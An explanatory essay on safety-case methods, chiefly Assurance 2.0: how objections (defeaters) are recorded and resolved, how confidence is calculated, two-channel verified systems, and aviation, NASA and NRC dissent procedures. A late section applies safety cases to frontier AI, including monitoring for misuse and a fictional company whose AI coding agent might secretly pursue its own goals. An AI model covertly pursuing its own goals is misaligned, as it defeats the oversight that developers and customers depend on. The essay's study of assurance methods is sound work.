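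*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, one of the projects funded through the call. Keystone, which has collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, aims to build software for running language models, with machine-checked proofs that the software works correctly. Several customers' questions may share one processor, and a fault could leak one customer's data to another or bring down the service. An engineer who doubts such a proof would probably question its model of the processor or of the attacker, as with seL4. The proof would not cover whether the language model's answers are safe to follow.

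## Assurance 2.0: how a safety case records and answers objections

An engineer who doubts a proof's model of a processor needs somewhere to record the doubt, and someone has to be responsible for answering it. In many industries, the doubt goes in the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes Assurance 2.0, a strict method for building safety cases in which objections become part of the argument.

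### What goes into a case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "the system shuts the reactor down whenever the pressure is too high". Evidence is an observation or measurement, such as test results. Each step of the argument derives a claim from simpler subclaims or from evidence, and has a written justification. Many steps also have a side-claim, which gives the conditions under which the step works. If engineers argue that a reactor is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete.

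In a safety case, a formal proof is evidence for one claim, that the code satisfies its specification. Separate claims state that the specification is right and that the prover can be trusted, so a specialist can object to one of them without disputing the rest.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what the evidence measures from what it is supposed to show. During the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from missions and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. The sample left out planes that had crashed, so the figures showed where a plane could take hits and still get home, not that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes. Nobody disputed the count, and the mistake was in the step from the count to the conclusion. If a safety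 case states the two as separate claims, an objector can challenge that step.

Every reasoning step in Assurance 2.0 must be deductive, so that the subclaims and side-claim together entail the conclusion. The finished case must also be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgment.

### One objection from start to finish

Bloomfield and colleagues trace an objection through a deliberately simple example. An electrician has installed a light and wants to show that it is OK. The argument has three subclaims (that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK) and a side-claim that nothing else needs considering. A reviewer attaches a defeater to the side-claim, objecting that these three are not enough.

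The reviewer hasn't yet given a reason, but the side-claim and the claim that the light is OK both immediately change from "true" to "unsupported". They don't change to "false", because losing a reason to believe a claim doesn't show that it is false.

The reviewer then explains that the bulb, switch or wiring might work now but fail soon. Any one of these failures would sustain the objection. The electrician replies that the bulb is a long-life LED, which refutes the part about the bulb. But nobody has shown that the switch and wiring will last, so the top claim stays unsupported. The developers accept that future failure is a fair concern and repair the case. They redefine "OK" to mean that the light works today and will probably keep working for a stated period, and the argument now has a branch for each. They mark the defeater as addressed and keep it in the file with an explanation.

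If the whole objection had been mistaken, the developers would have refuted it, and the original claim would have regained its status. They could also have accepted the objection as a residual doubt. Suppose one switch in 100,000 fails in its first year, and the only consequence is a dark hallway. The developers may accept that doubt if they can show its likelihood and worst consequence together fall below an agreed threshold. They must also count such doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

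The method has also been tried on a more realistic example, HARDENS, a demonstration of a digital reactor shutdown system that Galois developed using formal methods for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Bloomfield (2024), in *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, lists doubts that arose when his team reconstructed a safety case for it. One was about transliteration, where engineers rewrite a model in another language piece by piece. A resemblance between the two versions doesn't prove that they behave the same way, and VIPER had a similar gap between its two languages. Developers could refute the doubt by pointing to an equivalence proof that the reviewers had missed, or repair the case by producing one. Otherwise they would have to argue that the remaining risk was tolerable.

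Other doubts concerned handwritten code for the display and self-tests. Bloomfield acknowledges that some of the doubts may come from his team misunderstanding the project, and the exercise was not meant to decide whether HARDENS could protect a real reactor.

### Whether a finished case can be indefeasible

Many safety engineers think that safety arguments are inductive throughout. Ten thousand successful tests make it more likely that a system is safe, but the next test could still fail. On this view, making each step deductive only moves the uncertainty into premises such as "we have identified every hazard". Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein instead build confidence by eliminative induction, an idea they trace to Francis Bacon. They list the reasons why a claim might be false and eliminate as many as they can.

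Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the premises are plausible rather than certain, but they still insist on deduction. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, then either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. So the disagreement is largely about where to record the doubt. Recording it as a side-claim seems better for handling expert objections, since a critic can attack "the hazard list is complete" by naming a missing hazard, though stating the claim doesn't make the list any more complete.

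The demand for indefeasibility is harder to defend. A careful reviewer in 2016 might well have judged the Wi-Fi handshake proof indefeasible, a year before Vanhoef and Piessens published their attack. Bloomfield and Rushby ask only for confidence that no such surprise remains, so developers at least know when they may stop looking. But a team that thinks of fewer objections will reach that confidence sooner.

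Philosophers found another problem when they tried to define knowledge in a similar way. In an example published by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson in 1969, you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother has said that Tom was far away that day and that his twin brother was in the library. She is a habitual liar, and there is no twin. Hearing her statement would have shaken your belief, although you were right. A mistaken but convincing test report could likewise weaken confidence in the case for a safe system. No case can meet a standard that rules out the possibility of such reports, but if the standard rules out only accurate ones, assessors have to know which reports are accurate, and the experts may be arguing about that.

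*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative that is more sensitive to disagreement. It adapts criteria from risk research under which knowledge is strong only if experts broadly agree and certain other conditions hold. In the adapted version, a claim counts as true or false only if the evidence consistently supports one answer, the interpretation of that evidence is uncontroversial, and its sources and methods are trustworthy. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless people can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. One uncertain premise can make the top claim uncertain too.

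One example is a program that looks for cracks in photographs. It found as many cracks as human experts did in the same photographs, but experts might find more when they inspect the structure in person. Until someone settles that, the claim that the program matches a physical inspection stays uncertain.

If an interpretation must be uncontroversial, an expert with no good reason to object can disqualify it as easily as an expert with a good reason. Under Assurance 2.0, an objection also suspends a claim, but the claim's eventual status depends on what the investigation finds. That seems the better rule, provided someone investigates.

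### Calculating confidence before and after a dispute

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) assign probabilities only after reviewers have settled every defeater and judged the argument sound. While an objection is open, they treat the claim as unsupported and give it no probability. This prevents a high average from hiding a serious flaw, and works well before a system enters service. It is less helpful to an operator who must decide tonight whether to keep a system running and needs an interim estimate, such as the 3% collision risk calculated for the braking system.

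Their earlier methods multiplied confidences together or added up doubts, as in Adams's bound. Large cases then got very low scores almost regardless of how good the argument was. In the new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims. Here are the results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Result |
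|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Each builds on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.87 |
| All address the same concerns, with complete overlap | the highest of the three | 0.90 |
| All address the same concerns, independently | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

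In the second row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the later subclaims given that the earlier ones are true. The same three starting figures can give anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so a dispute about how the subclaims are related may matter more than a dispute about any one of them.

The result is then multiplied by confidence in the side-claim. Suppose reactor software must contain no unreachable code, because a fault might cause such code to run. Engineers are 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. Let the side-claim be that both methods were independent and examined the version that will run in the reactor, with 99% confidence. Confidence in the claim is then

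0.995 × 0.99, or 98.5%.

Suppose an expert criticises the tests, and after an investigation the engineers' confidence in them falls to 50%. The doubt rises to 0.50 × 0.10, or 5%, and overall confidence falls to 94%. If the expert instead finds signs that both methods examined an old version of the software, and confidence in the side-claim falls to 70%, overall confidence falls to about 70%. The second objection lowers confidence far more because it affects both kinds of evidence.

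Multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim assumes that the evidence is worthless if the side-claim is false. That is reasonable if the engineers examined the wrong software. If the expert had disputed only the independence of the two methods, multiplying would lower confidence too much, since testing alone would still justify 95% confidence.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway studied 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. In one method, cutting confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate 89.9% confidence in safety when confidence in the list's completeness is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. They would reject the 0.01% case before calculating anything.

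Assurance 2.0 gives the same answer to an objection about averages. If 19 subclaims have a confidence of 99% and one has 5%, the average is 94%, even if a disaster could follow from the weak one being false. The logical check is meant to come before the confidence calculation, and reviewers would surely reject a subclaim at 5%. But they could reasonably disagree about whether to call a subclaim at 70% true, and the check would then depend on the same judgment as the number.

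Graydon and Holloway also point out that averages can depend on how people divide the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. Weighting the subclaims by risk is a simpler safeguard. If the original subclaim carries half the risk and the ten new ones share that half, the weighted average stays at 72.5%.

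### A verified channel that may be perfect

Even a disputed proof can lower the risk of failure. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, separates the chance that a system has a fault from the chance that it fails if it has one. A system without faults never fails, so for each demand, or occasion when the system must act,

P(failure) = P(failure if faulty) × P(faulty).

Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that the software was faulty and typically required tests showing a failure rate below one in 1,000. If they had accepted 90% confidence that it had no faults, tests showing a rate below one in 100 would have been enough.

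The same reasoning helps to explain how regulators can certify airliners, for which no feasible amount of testing would suffice. Let p be the probability that the software is free of faults, and q its chance of failing on each flight if it isn't. The chance of n flights without a failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.

This never falls below p, however large n becomes. An objection that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore lowers the guaranteed minimum to 0.7. Operating without failures can raise the estimate above the minimum. Rushby describes certifying an aircraft for its first few months, when there are few flights, and then using each period without failures to justify the next.

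Bev Littlewood and Rushby extended this approach to systems with two channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. Channel A is complicated, and engineers know its failure rate from tests. Channel B is simple and formally verified, so it is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail on any demand. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be unsafe, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. This gives

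P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

Suppose channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and channel B has a 0.01 chance of being imperfect. The bound is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. If experts dispute a premise of B's proof and the chance of imperfection rises to 0.3, the bound rises to 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 demands. The risk may be thirty times higher than the operator thought, but the bound is still less than a third of channel A's own failure rate.

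The calculation assumes that either channel alone is enough, that A's test demands resemble real ones, and that "perfect" means correct in actual use rather than merely consistent with a specification. Hardware breakdowns and unnecessary shutdowns triggered by B need separate treatment.

It also assumes that uncertainty about A is unrelated to uncertainty about B. This fails if, for instance, both teams worked from the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby allow for that by setting aside a probability C for a shared problem and assuming that the system always fails if there is one:

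P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If C is 0.0001, the dispute about B raises the bound from 0.00011 to 0.0004, less than a fourfold increase. But if an expert challenges the shared requirement and raises C to 0.01, the bound rises above 0.01. As with the two methods for finding unreachable code, the more serious objection is to what the channels have in common.

### What aviation, NASA and the nuclear regulator require

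DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main guidance on airliner software. A developer who wants credit for a proof must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption, including those about the computer that will run the software and the range of its data. So the developer can't answer an expert who disputes an assumption just by pointing to the proof. DO-333 has no formula for how far confidence should fall if the justification is weak, so reviewers have to judge that themselves.

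NASA has a procedure for dissent within its projects. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent, which goes to the next level of management and can go as far as the Administrator. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. NASA prefers to resolve disputes between a project manager and independent technical authorities before anyone acts on the decision, but the manager may proceed "at risk" in the meantime if that seems best for the project and the next level of management knows.

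The NRC has separate procedures for disputing draft and settled decisions. An employee who disagrees with a draft can attach a written non-concurrence. Managers must respond to it, but may still approve the document. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a differing professional opinion. A three-person panel, including one member chosen by the employee, reviews it. Filing one doesn't automatically suspend the agency's position.

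Both organisations therefore allow work to continue during a dissent, while an Assurance 2.0 case would remain open. The two approaches are compatible, because a manager can accept the risk of proceeding without claiming to have answered the objection. But people may begin to treat an uneventful period as an answer to the objection. The space shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

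### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have begun to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In 2025 Stephen Barrett and others applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model could not give serious help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, though they thought the attempt improved the case.

One claim was that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. It had three subclaims: that monitoring would detect any new kind of attack within a day, that staff would update the safety case within five days, and that they would take the system offline within a day of finding that it was no longer safe. Confidence in these was 48%, 81% and 56%. Each step depends on the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the figures and get 21.8%. If an expert argued that 48% was much too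 low for the monitoring, raising it even to 100% would bring the result to only 45%, so the developer would do better to improve the other steps than to argue about this one.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, address the worry that AI can now produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody responsible understands. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain, challenge and revise a case and use it to make predictions, and to list what they don't understand. The case must also show sufficient agreement with outside sources or explain the lack of it. This is a sensible way to treat expert disagreement, because it requires a reason for departing from other experts' views without letting a majority decide.

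They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, which might secretly pursue its own goals. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but don't yet know how well the tests work. They also note that frontier developers don't currently give customers safety cases for the models they sell. A customer building a case for a robot therefore can't see what the developer assumed about the model, and has no list of premises to show an outside expert.

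### Vague, repeated and bad-faith objections

If any open objection can suspend a claim, people with enough time can hold up a project indefinitely, and AI has made objections easy to produce. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on objections that language models wrote to safety cases. Three reviewers assessed 171 of these objections. About 52% gave concrete information about what was wrong, where, and why it mattered, and only about 5% were beyond repair. Eight practitioners who used a tool that generates such objections added about 32% of them to their cases. In that study, people and the model each found some problems that the other missed.

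Viger argues that an AI system's invented objections create false doubt rather than false confidence, so they lead to excess caution instead of danger. That is mostly right, but assessing them also takes reviewers' time. If a tool wrote 1,000 objections and each took 20 minutes to assess, the work would take more than 300 hours, and at Viger's rate about 680 of the objections would never enter the case. Reviewers tired by this work might then dismiss an important objection.

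A standard form can discourage vague objections. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain in *Defeater Cards* that several published objections amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard card to fill in for each objection. The card records the disputed claim, the reason for the objection, its assumptions, its likely severity and where it came from. It also records the contributors' expertise, any disagreement among reviewers, and whether the objection is still open.

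One of Gohar and colleagues' cards concerns a drone that must detect other aircraft while out of its pilot's sight. The safety case assumed that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. According to the card, combining them can magnify errors when the sensors are badly calibrated, and the drone reacted late in two of eight test flights. The proposed remedy is not available for every drone. An engineer can check each of these statements. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two very different systems, but they leave studies of how well reviewers use them to future work.

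Assurance 2.0 keeps refuted defeaters together with the answers, so the developers need to answer an objection only once and can refer anyone who repeats it to the record. They should reopen the matter only if there is new evidence or a new argument, or if the system or its surroundings have changed.

Bad faith is a poor reason to dismiss an objection that others can check. A competitor who wants to delay a rival's car may still be right about its brakes. Motive matters more when the objection depends on the objector's word, such as a report of a failure that nobody else saw. Reviewers who receive more objections than they can handle can start with those that would do the most harm if true and are quick to test.

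Developers can abuse the process too. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its case with minor objections, refutes them all and leaves out the serious ones. A case with 200 refuted objections may look thoroughly examined when it isn't. To counter this, Gohar and colleagues suggest having outsiders assess the case and automatically searching past failures for objections it has missed. An assessor could also show the record of objections to the system's strongest critics and ask whether it includes their own.
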